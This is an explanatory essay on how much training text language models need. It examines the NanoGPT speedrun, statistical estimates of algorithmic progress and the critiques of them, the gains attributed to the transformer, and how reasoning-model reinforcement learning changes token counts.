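The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on held-out FineWeb text falls to 3.28. Here the stream of training text is fixed instead, and contestants may change almost anything else about the model and its training. The starting point was Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes to train. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reports that this model was trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb.

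Jordan (2024) reports in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's project page, that the three-minute record of early 2025 used 0.73 billion tokens, down from 2.67 billion for an intermediate version. Overall, the number of tokens fell about 14-fold and training time fell 15-fold, so nearly all the speedup came from reaching the same performance with fewer tokens.

By June 2026, the record had fallen to 77 seconds (Wang, 2026). If the whole improvement since early 2025 had come from using fewer tokens, the count would now be about 0.3 billion. Contestants also made each token faster to process, so the true count is probably between 0.3 and 0.73 billion.

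One large saving came from Muon, an optimizer developed for the contest. The gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to lower the loss, is usually much stronger in some directions than in others, so ordinary optimizers move a layer's parameters mostly along a few directions. Muon rescales each update so that the steps are roughly equal in all directions, and the model also learns patterns that would otherwise produce only small changes. Jordan estimates that Muon makes training about 1.5 times as data-efficient and adds less than 2% to the running time.

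Other savings came from a newer way of encoding word positions, normalization inside the attention layers, shortcuts between distant layers and better-tuned learning rates. Contestants also added tables that give each token extra numbers for the attention layers. At GPT-2's vocabulary and width, each table adds about 39 million parameters but hardly any compute, because the model looks up only one row per token. The contest keeps only active parameters near 124 million, so the tables can raise the total parameter count. Some of the token saving may come from a larger model rather than a better way of learning.

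A training run can set a speed record without using less text. *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account of the records in mid-2025, describes one change that removed part of a layer and partly made up for it with more training steps, so training took less time but used more text. Most of the engineering changes in that account, such as faster communication between chips, had no effect on the number of tokens.

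Over the whole contest, though, such changes mattered little. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the tokens and training compute of each record, and concluded that using less compute accounted for almost all the progress. Everything else, such as better use of the hardware, contributed a factor of about 1.1.

A newer track of the contest measures learning more directly by fixing the model and the text and counting the training steps needed to reach a target loss. Only the optimizer and a few related settings can change. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that people had reduced the count from 3,500 steps to 2,990, and that an AI agent then reached 2,930. If every step reads the same amount of text, the agent's version used 16% less text than the 3,500-step baseline, which already used Muon. The company's two agents needed about 10,000 training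 runs, and most of their gains came from combining and tuning published methods. When the company required new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

### Why the speedrun saved more than the yearly recipes

The speedrun's 14-fold saving is not directly comparable with the 1.9-fold saving from the yearly recipes, because the speedrun holds the number of active parameters nearly fixed. The corrected Chinchilla formula, applied to the speedrun's two token counts, gives a compute saving of about 15-fold and, if the model could be resized, a token saving of about 3.8-fold. This calculation assumes that the newer method shrinks the formula's size and data terms by the same proportion. The estimate is rough because the formula was fitted to different text.

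The speedrun's 3.8-fold saving is still larger than the essay's 1.9-fold saving. The speedrun's baseline was a copy of an old model that no one had tuned for speed, and changing the learning rate and position encoding alone cut its training time from 45 to 31 minutes. Dozens of contributors then spent two years tuning for one model size and one loss target. The essay's researchers used each year's recipe largely as published and measured it on benchmarks, where scores may rise only slightly when loss improves.

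The contest's dates also don't show when the savings were discovered. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, used an AI model to classify the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Training became 31 times faster by March 2026. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and new ideas a factor of 1.6. Most of the drop in tokens therefore comes from combining methods that were already known by 2024 but weren't used to train GPT-2.

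### Do the savings survive at larger scale?

The largest runs in the experiment on yearly recipes used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/30,000 of GPT-3's training compute, and the speedrun uses even less. Some improvements have still carried over to much larger models. For example, Muon was used to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

The best evidence for the speedrun's other methods comes from somewhat larger models. Jordan scaled up the October 18, 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2's HellaSwag score for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's reproduction, a 2.5-fold saving. On the small model, that day's records were 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than the baseline.

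A second track of the contest, for models of about 350 million parameters, shows a similar reduction. Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a later copy of the project page, lists a baseline of 5.8 hours and a first record of 29.3 minutes, achieved mainly by scaling up the small track's methods. That is a 12-fold speedup, compared with the 15-fold speedup the small track had reached by then. Jordan agrees that some of the methods probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

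Small experiments can also undervalue a recipe. Many changes since GPT-2 were meant to keep large runs from failing, for instance by preventing sudden jumps in the loss or making longer inputs fit in memory. A model that trains without trouble for a few minutes doesn't benefit from these changes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the newest recipe in the comparison, devotes one of its main chapters to the stability of pretraining. The essay's researchers argue that such work mainly made more compute usable, which a measure of compute saved at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't capture.

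The advantage of better text may instead shrink as models grow. A small model has limited capacity, so removing useless pages helps it a lot, while a large model can learn from the good pages and is hurt less by the bad ones. Rankings of corpora seem fairly stable over a modest range of model sizes, though the better corpus can still lose some of its advantage. In a test with 25 corpora and models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters, the better of two corpora at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion about 80% of the time.

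The largest runs have a further difficulty, which is that strict filters leave too little text. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to go through FineWeb-Edu about 11 times, and one trained on 36 trillion, like the Qwen3 model described earlier, about 28 times. Suppose the filtered corpus has U unique tokens, the run needs D tokens, and a repeated token is worth on average a fraction v of a fresh one. The filtered corpus then does better than a single pass over unfiltered text only if each of its fresh tokens is worth more than

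D / (U + v(D − U))

unfiltered ones. For 15 trillion training tokens and v of one half, roughly Chai and Xiong's value after ten passes in overtrained models, the threshold is 1.8. A token saving of 2 to 3.5 would clear it. At 36 trillion tokens, if the average repeat were worth only a tenth of a fresh token, the threshold would be 7.5, and the strict filter would do worse than no filter.

This calculation assumes that the value of filtered text doesn't change with model size, but Chai and Xiong measured v only in small models. Developers also have options between one strict filter and no filter, such as loosening the filter as the run gets longer or repeating only the best sources, as OpenAI did with Wikipedia for GPT-3.

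The value of a repeated token also depends on the recipe. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of text and found that more passes or more parameters eventually made the models overfit, meaning they fit the training text at the expense of predicting new text. The best weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters toward zero, was 30 times stronger than usual. With that setting, increasing the model's size kept improving results from the same text. Stricter filtering leaves less text to repeat, so better training methods can make it worthwhile in longer runs.

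### Does better text count as data efficiency?

Using better training text improves data efficiency if the term means how few tokens a model needs to reach a given score. The objection is that the model hasn't become better at learning, and may learn no more than before from any given text.

A better optimizer works on any text, so a developer can reuse it on each new corpus, whereas a filter uses up the supply of raw text by discarding some of it. A filter as strict as DataComp-LM's discards 98% of the raw text, and a three- or fourfold saving in tokens read can't make up for that loss. Such a filter therefore does little for a developer who is short of text, even though some of what it discards is duplicates.

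Gundlach argues that much of the apparent improvement in data is actually better use of data. OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 far more efficiently on pages of the same quality if it had collected a larger corpus in 2019, trained on it once, and known the best balance between model size and amount of text. He therefore doubts that most progress came from better text, at least for general language ability. He finds that explanation more plausible for specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where a model gains more from text on exactly the right subject.

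## Do statistical estimates show progress in using data or in using compute?

Controlled experiments cover only a few recipes and small training budgets. Ho and colleagues instead collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much better newer models performed for their size and amount of training text. In their central estimates, nearly all the gain in efficiency comes from better use of data, but the evidence for that split is weak.

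### Adding progress to the scaling formula

The team gathered more than 400 models with published results on three standard test texts, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. For 231 models, they also had the date, the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset. They then let both terms of the Chinchilla formula shrink over time:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the yearly rates at which the size term and the data term shrink if N and D stay the same. A newer model therefore does as well as a model from the reference date with N × e^(pt/α) parameters and D × e^(qt/β) training tokens. These are the newer model's effective parameters and effective data.

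In the preferred version, E is zero because the results were too noisy to estimate it, and D counts each training text once, however often the model read it. The central estimates are α = 0.068, p = 0.004, β = 0.040 and q = 0.036. They imply these doubling times:

effective data: (β/q) × ln 2 = (0.040/0.036) × 0.693 = 0.77 years

effective parameters: (α/p) × ln 2 = (0.068/0.004) × 0.693 = 11.8 years

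Effective data would double every 9 months and effective parameters only every 12 years. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, the two growth rates add, so effective compute would double about every 8.7 months. The paper's own estimate is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

If these estimates were right, the amount of text needed for a fixed loss would have fallen by 59% a year, or about 220-fold over six years. The experiments on yearly recipes and corpora implied a 3.9-fold reduction over six years. Differences in the periods and tests can hardly explain such a large gap.

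Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement between the two models in each pair among four causes. Each cause's share depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged the shares over all possible orders.

| From | To | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| Recurrent network, 2016 | GPT-3 | 64.1% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 9.3% |
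| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

A recurrent network reads text one token at a time, while the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later models, processes all the tokens in a passage together during training. In every row, the share for data efficiency is at least six times the share for parameter efficiency. But the shares come from the same values of p and q, so they aren't separate evidence for the split.

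### Why the split is so uncertain

Neither yearly rate differs significantly from zero. The 95% interval runs from −0.058 to 0.032 for p and from −0.002 to 0.080 for q. When the team refitted the formula to random resamples of the models, a higher p usually came with a lower q, but their sum was positive in 95% of the resamples. The results therefore show that models improved, but not which term improved.

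In the fitted model, a higher p can offset a lower q. For the smallest model and dataset at the reference date, the size term is 2.49 and the data term is 2.16, so a year of progress lowers the loss by 0.004 × 2.49 + 0.036 × 2.16, or 0.088. Raising p from 0.004 to 0.030 and lowering q from 0.036 to 0.006 gives the same reduction, and both new values are within their intervals. Effective parameters would then double every 19 months and effective data only every 4.6 years. Models with unusual combinations of size and data could show which pair of rates is right, but parameters and datasets mostly grew together, and both grew over time.

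The paper reports several other versions of the fit. The doubling times below follow from their central estimates.

| Version | Effective data | Effective parameters | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 9 months | 12 years | 9 months |
| With E estimated | 10 months | 6 years | 9 months |
| Allowing for similar models from the same paper | 16 months | 2 years | 10 months |
| With a separate advantage for transformers | 4 months | halve every 19 months | 6 months |
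| Counting repeated passes over the data | 3 months | halve every 16 months | 3 months |

In the first three versions, the rate for compute barely changes, but the split changes a lot. The last two imply that each parameter became less useful over time. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that the fit overstates progress in data to compensate.

The team also tested how well each version predicted a model left out of the fit. The average squared error was 0.0486 with progress in both data and parameters, 0.0487 with progress only in data, 0.0493 with progress only in parameters, and 0.063 with no progress in either. These results provide almost no evidence against the view that all the progress was in parameters.

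The best ratio of training tokens to parameters provides a more direct check. If effective data had grown much faster than effective parameters, developers would have needed less and less text for a model of a given size. With the central estimates, the best ratio at a fixed training compute would fall about 1.8-fold a year, from Chinchilla's 20 in 2022 to around 6 by 2024. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 instead imply about 32 at Chinchilla's compute. The two developers used different text, and Ho and colleagues warn against using their constants to choose model sizes, but the measured ratios give no evidence of such a fall.

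Even a reliable value of q wouldn't show whether progress came from better training text or from a better way of learning from it. In the paper's example, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a fixed amount of training text lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.27 to 5.59. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The estimated progress lowers perplexity by about 10% a year, so this change in the text equaled nearly four years of progress.

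Ho himself calls the split "pretty weak evidence" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameter efficiency.

### Image recognition seemed to show the opposite

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had applied a similar method to models that classify pictures from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. The study found that newer methods mostly saved compute. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, attributes more than 75% of the progress in methods to better use of compute.

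Their estimate of the yearly rate for data was positive but not statistically significant, at 0.019 with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089. Combined with their exponent of 0.063 for data, the central value implies that effective data doubled about every 2.3 years. That is much slower than for compute, but it isn't evidence that methods for using data didn't improve.

The two studies also divide progress differently. Ho and colleagues separate parameters from data, while Erdil and Besiroglu separate compute from data, which they count as the number of images in the training set. Suppose a new method lets an image model reach the same accuracy after half as many passes over the same images. By Erdil and Besiroglu's measure, that saves compute but no data. If a language model reaches the same loss after training on half as much fresh text, it saves both. An improvement in learning speed can therefore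 count as compute progress in one study and data progress in the other.

Image models also varied too little in their training data to give a precise answer. Several of the well-known models in the study used the same number of images as AlexNet, the 2012 model used as the baseline. Erdil and Besiroglu added assumptions about the likely size of each effect, because about 5% of resamples gave unrealistic values for data without those assumptions. In a discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* on the forum LessWrong, one of the two researchers said that models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would help a lot. Few such models exist, since developers have little reason to make new methods work well on small budgets.

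### Do better developers choose more or less data?

The formula for language models assumes that all developers in a given year are equally good at using parameters and text, which is clearly false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what happens when a developer's skill also affects how much data it uses.

A developer with unusually good methods may not collect a large dataset because it can beat its competitors without one. Its strong results with little text make additional text look less valuable than it is, which lowers the estimate of β. Since datasets grew over time, the fit then attributes more of the improvement to the passing years, which raises the estimate of q. Both errors raise q/β, the growth rate of effective data. If the most skilled developers instead use the most text, the fit attributes the effect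 of their skill to the size of their datasets and underestimates progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho's collection. He set true progress at 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when the correlation between skill and data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The size of the error depends heavily on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

He also compares the estimate of 0.04 for β with about 0.37 from the Chinchilla experiments, where every model used the same methods. Replacing 0.04 with 0.37 while keeping q unchanged makes progress about nine times slower, so by the formula, effective data would double only about every seven years. He calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two studies could differ for many other reasons.

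One such reason is that Ho's preferred formula has no floor under the loss (E is zero). In the corrected Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model's loss falls from 2.88 to 2.28 as its training text grows from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens, and to 2.01 at 100 billion. Fitting those losses without a floor would give an exponent of about 0.10 over the first step and 0.05 over the second, instead of the true value of 0.37. The missing floor would shrink q in about the same proportion, so q/β would hardly change.

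Ho and colleagues consider the missing floor an unlikely cause, because adding one barely changed their exponents. But the fitted floor was zero for one of the Wikipedia tests, so that check is weak evidence about the effect of a realistic floor. The ninefold correction may therefore be far too large. The simulations don't depend on that correction, and they show that the rate could be wrong in either direction.

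Gopher, from 2021, illustrates the difference between developers. It reached the same HellaSwag scores as two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of their compute, according to a reader's comment on a later essay about the sources of progress. Like Touvron and colleagues, the essay's author suspected that the reason was Gopher's books, which held about 20 times as much text as those used for the other two. A formula in which quality rises smoothly with the year can't represent this case.

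Ho describes the critique as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". According to Epoch AI, Whitfill also found an error in the study's code, but it changed the results only slightly. With updated data, the central estimate is still that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, but the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

### How much progress came from the transformer?

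Ho and colleagues extrapolated their rate to estimate a 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2014 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT team led by Gundlach tried to trace a saving of that size to particular inventions. They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one.

Most of the changes had little effect. A newer way of encoding word positions made training 1.44 times as compute-efficient, and a newer activation function 1.17 times. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. Moving the normalization step earlier in each layer helped most, making training 1.87 times as compute-efficient.

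The gains also overlapped, as they had for the yearly recipes and corpora. Reverting four components together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, compared with 3.55 from multiplying their separate effects. Moving from an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before the transformer, to the modern transformer gave a measured saving of 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold from multiplying the separate gains.

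The team explains most of the remaining gap by scale. When they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, the avoidable loss fell as compute to the power 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. The compute advantage of the transformer therefore grows roughly as compute to the power

1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage about 1.9 times as large. Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, these trends give a total saving of 3,360-fold over an LSTM:

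| Change | Compute saving at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's split of compute | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts layers and smaller changes | about 2.6-fold | 12% |

The total is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than that of any run. With the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485-fold if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. Ho's team had estimated only a 7.2-fold saving from the transformer, but their method assumed that the transformer lowered the loss by the same percentage at every scale.

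The accounting measures savings in compute rather than in training tokens. If LSTMs and modern transformers had the same best ratio of tokens to parameters, a 3,360-fold compute saving would mean about 58 times fewer tokens. But the paper doesn't give the best ratio for LSTMs, so the real token saving could be larger or smaller.

Chinchilla's split between parameters and tokens saved compute by using more text, as it would have for GPT-3. Under the MIT team's version of the 2020 rule, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would be used to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. With the original Chinchilla constants, which the team used, a model with 3.2 billion parameters reaches the same loss after 183 billion tokens. That takes 3.7 times less compute but 4.2 times as much text. With the corrected constants, reaching that loss takes 2.4 times less compute but 3.2 times as much text.

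This part of the saving shouldn't appear in Ho's estimate. His team's formula already includes the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a better balance between them lowers the predicted loss without any change in p or q. Some of the apparent agreement between the two studies may therefore be a coincidence.

GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the 352-fold saving had mostly happened by 2020. The later savings came from Chinchilla's split of compute between parameters and tokens, which requires more text, and from other changes that reduced compute by a factor of at most 2.6. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a 2.6-fold compute saving means only about 1.6 times fewer tokens. The MIT team left better training text out of the total because they judged the published estimates of its effect, at most threefold, to be too uncertain.

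### Byrnes's account and Ho's response

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the essay that prompted the comparison with Gopher, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that the 8-month doubling time is mostly an artifact. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute, an LSTM would have needed a larger budget to match each later model, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The method would have shown steady progress even though no one had improved anything after the switch.

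This argument is only partly convincing. As a commenter pointed out, Ho's dataset includes many post-2018 models that differ in date and compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same resources, the fit should in principle show no progress. Ho's team also tried fitting separate exponents for transformers, but this version was slightly worse than the preferred one at predicting the performance of models left out of the fit. Still, compute and date were so closely correlated that the fit may not have separated their effects well.

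Byrnes guesses that better learning methods, apart from the transformer itself, have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, that would save at most about a factor of three in tokens. The yearly recipes implied a 1.9-fold saving from 2019 to 2025, within that limit. Another commenter objected that the MIT study had tested only six of more than 40 known improvements, and none of the recent ones in DeepSeek's and Kimi's models. A co-author replied that the study was meant to cover only the period up to mid-2023.

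Byrnes gives better text a larger role, at least for benchmark scores. His example is nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests dividing this drop into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from software that uses the hardware better, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better text. He chose these numbers to show that his account could explain the total, and didn't measure them separately. His factor for text is still larger than his factor for learning methods, which agrees with the controlled experiments.

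He doubts that better training text explains much of Ho's estimate, because it only slightly improves loss on a fixed test text. The drop in perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59 shows that the improvement isn't always slight. Adding pages from the same source as the test can lower the loss a lot, although it may do little to lower the loss on other kinds of text.

Ho's 2026 article accepts much of this criticism. He thinks that better text and the growing advantage of a few inventions at larger scales both matter, and that most existing estimates, including his own, are misleading because they omit these effects. He is more cautious about the MIT results because they rely on a long extrapolation. An earlier version of those results extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP and found a saving of more than 20,000-fold. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute,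 and thinks better text explains this more easily than inventions that help only at larger scales.

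## Does training after pretraining change the count?

The savings estimated so far concern pretraining, but developers put almost every model that people use through post-training as well.

Instruction tuning means training a model on examples of requests and good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. OpenAI did this to GPT-3 and then trained it further on human ratings of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model almost certainly contained no more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was much better at doing what people asked.

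Reinforcement learning can add more. In 2024, OpenAI used it to train o1, the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. The table compares o1 with three other OpenAI models. The losses were measured on OpenAI's own computer code, using the models before reinforcement learning. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Both columns come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on figures Anthropic published.

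| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points with almost the same loss. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 24-point gap between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the original index. If o1 and GPT-4o share a pretrained model, as their equal losses suggest, then o1 gained 15 points over GPT-4o with no new pretraining text. GPT-4.5 had much more pretraining and a clearly lower loss, but it scored below o1.

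The same pattern holds over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The ECI score rose from 126 to 152 over the same period. The number of pretraining tokens could still have changed, however. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4, so it would have needed more text or a better way of learning from it to reach a similar loss.

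### How much pretraining did reasoning training replace?

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

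On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to about nine times as much pretraining compute. Estimates from two mathematics benchmarks and from Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. If the ratio of tokens to parameters were fixed, a tenfold gain in compute would be equivalent to pretraining on about 3.2 times as many tokens, with a range of 1 to 10 times.

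That is close to the 3.9-fold saving derived from six years of better recipes and training text, although the two figures come from different tests and very different scales. About half of the gain from reasoning, on a multiplicative scale, came from letting the model think for longer when it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Part of the saving in pretraining text therefore depends on generating more text every time someone uses the model.

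The estimate rests on guesses about which pretrained model each reasoning model came from. The curve also attributes all of the GPT series' progress to compute, although some of it came from better methods. This makes extra compute look more useful than it was, so the estimate may understate the gain from reasoning. On the other hand, mathematics and science questions suit reasoning models unusually well. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were very small on a creative writing test and on guessing where a photograph was taken.

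People dispute whether such gains count as efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes reinforcement learning among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'", since it gives models abilities they lacked before. A commenter replied that it is a saving like any other, because a small model with this training can match a larger one without it. This is true for scores that a larger model could have reached through pretraining alone. But for hard mathematics or long programming tasks, perhaps no amount of ordinary text would have been enough, and Ho and Berg themselves warn that a very large equivalent could be purely fictional because so much text doesn't exist.

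### Open models at the same perplexity

Open models allow a more direct test, because anyone can measure their loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published in November 2026, examined 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured how well each one's pretrained version predicted text written after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted

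ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

where log-perplexity is another name for loss, and a, b and c are constants. The value of c shows how fast capability rises when perplexity stays the same. It came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so capability at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the open frontier, with an interval of 35 to 75%.

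The fit accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and the result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code or other text. But c captures everything that changed with time, including longer reasoning and training aimed at the benchmarks. Models with the same perplexity may also have been trained on different numbers of tokens, so the 52% can't be read as a saving in tokens. It suggests that about half of the recent progress in open models didn't require the pretrained model to get better at predicting text. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for closed models.

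The timing of progress at the largest companies also points to post-training. The best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist attributes that speed-up to OpenAI's models and writes that Anthropic's had a similar one only in late 2025. He suspects this is because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months, which makes their effects hard to separate.

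### How much does a model learn from its own attempts?

In reinforcement learning, the training text is mostly the model's own attempts. This text is synthetic, like the phi models' textbooks, but the new information comes from the checker, the program that scores the attempts, rather than from a stronger model.

There is very little of it per token. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, compares the two kinds of training in bits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 65,000 carries at most 16 bits. Much of this is predictable from the preceding text, so a pretraining token gives the model about 3 bits of new information for most of the run. An attempt that the checker marks only as right or wrong gives at most one bit, however long it is. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information is

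−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is one bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when p is 10% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%. The model therefore learns little from problems that are very hard or very easy for it.

Ord estimates that early reasoning models typically used 10,000 tokens per attempt, which works out to less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. For long programming tasks, he guesses a million tokens per attempt. Across these two lengths, pretraining would supply 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token.

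These figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and they don't measure how useful the information is. Knowing whether a proof is correct is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment online. A checker can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches a narrow range of skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. A model that sometimes solves a problem already has most of the knowledge it needs, and a few bits can be enough to make it use that knowledge reliably.

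### Adding the generated tokens to DeepSeek's count

DeepSeek has published enough about R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, to estimate its total training tokens. R1-Zero started from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature*, the reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. That makes 512 answers per step and about 5.3 million in total. Over the run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

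The finished R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem. If every attempt in R1-Zero's training had been that long, the model would have generated 64 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the pretraining count. The real number is probably lower, because its answers were much shorter early in the run. DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens, and to 65,536 after step 8,200, so the total can't exceed 211 billion tokens, or 1.4%. At one bit per attempt, the right-or-wrong feedback would total less than a megabyte.

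Later models may have generated far more tokens during reinforcement learning. Generating a token and then training on it takes about a third more compute than training on a pretraining token. The number of generated tokens is therefore about three quarters of the pretraining count, multiplied by the ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute. The table applies this formula to a model with DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

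| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Generated tokens | Total tokens | Increase in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (R1-Zero, at 12,000 tokens per attempt) | 0.06 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 0.4% |
| 20% | 2.2 trillion | 17.0 trillion | 15% |
| 100% | 11.1 trillion | 25.9 trillion | 75% |

The middle row uses the most extra training compute that Ho and Berg thought likely for the early reasoning models in their comparison. The last row shows where the trend seemed to be heading. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calculates that if compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would approach the total compute of the largest training runs within about a year. Developers have planned for long runs. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to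 keep improving over many thousands of steps, with scores rising roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of training tokens.

As with filtered text, the right total depends on what is scarce. Generated tokens belong in the count if compute is scarce, but they hardly matter if human writing is scarce, when the relevant limit is the supply of problems with checkable answers. Generated text can also be used to train another model. The finished DeepSeek-V3 had learned partly from the output of an earlier reasoning model, so even a model not marketed for reasoning may get some of its ability from tokens that are missing from its own count.

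### Loss curves without token counts

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure when agreeing on safety limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the figures for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the later rate, OpenAI would have covered the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in about two months.

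Anthropic responded in December with its own curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now the company's chief science officer. The curve runs from the first Claude model to models that Anthropic hasn't released. Each company measured loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

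Both charts plot loss against time, not training tokens, so neither can show whether models came to need less text. Loss can fall because of larger models, more text or better use of either, and a single curve can't separate these causes. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help, but it still wouldn't show how the compute was split between parameters and tokens.

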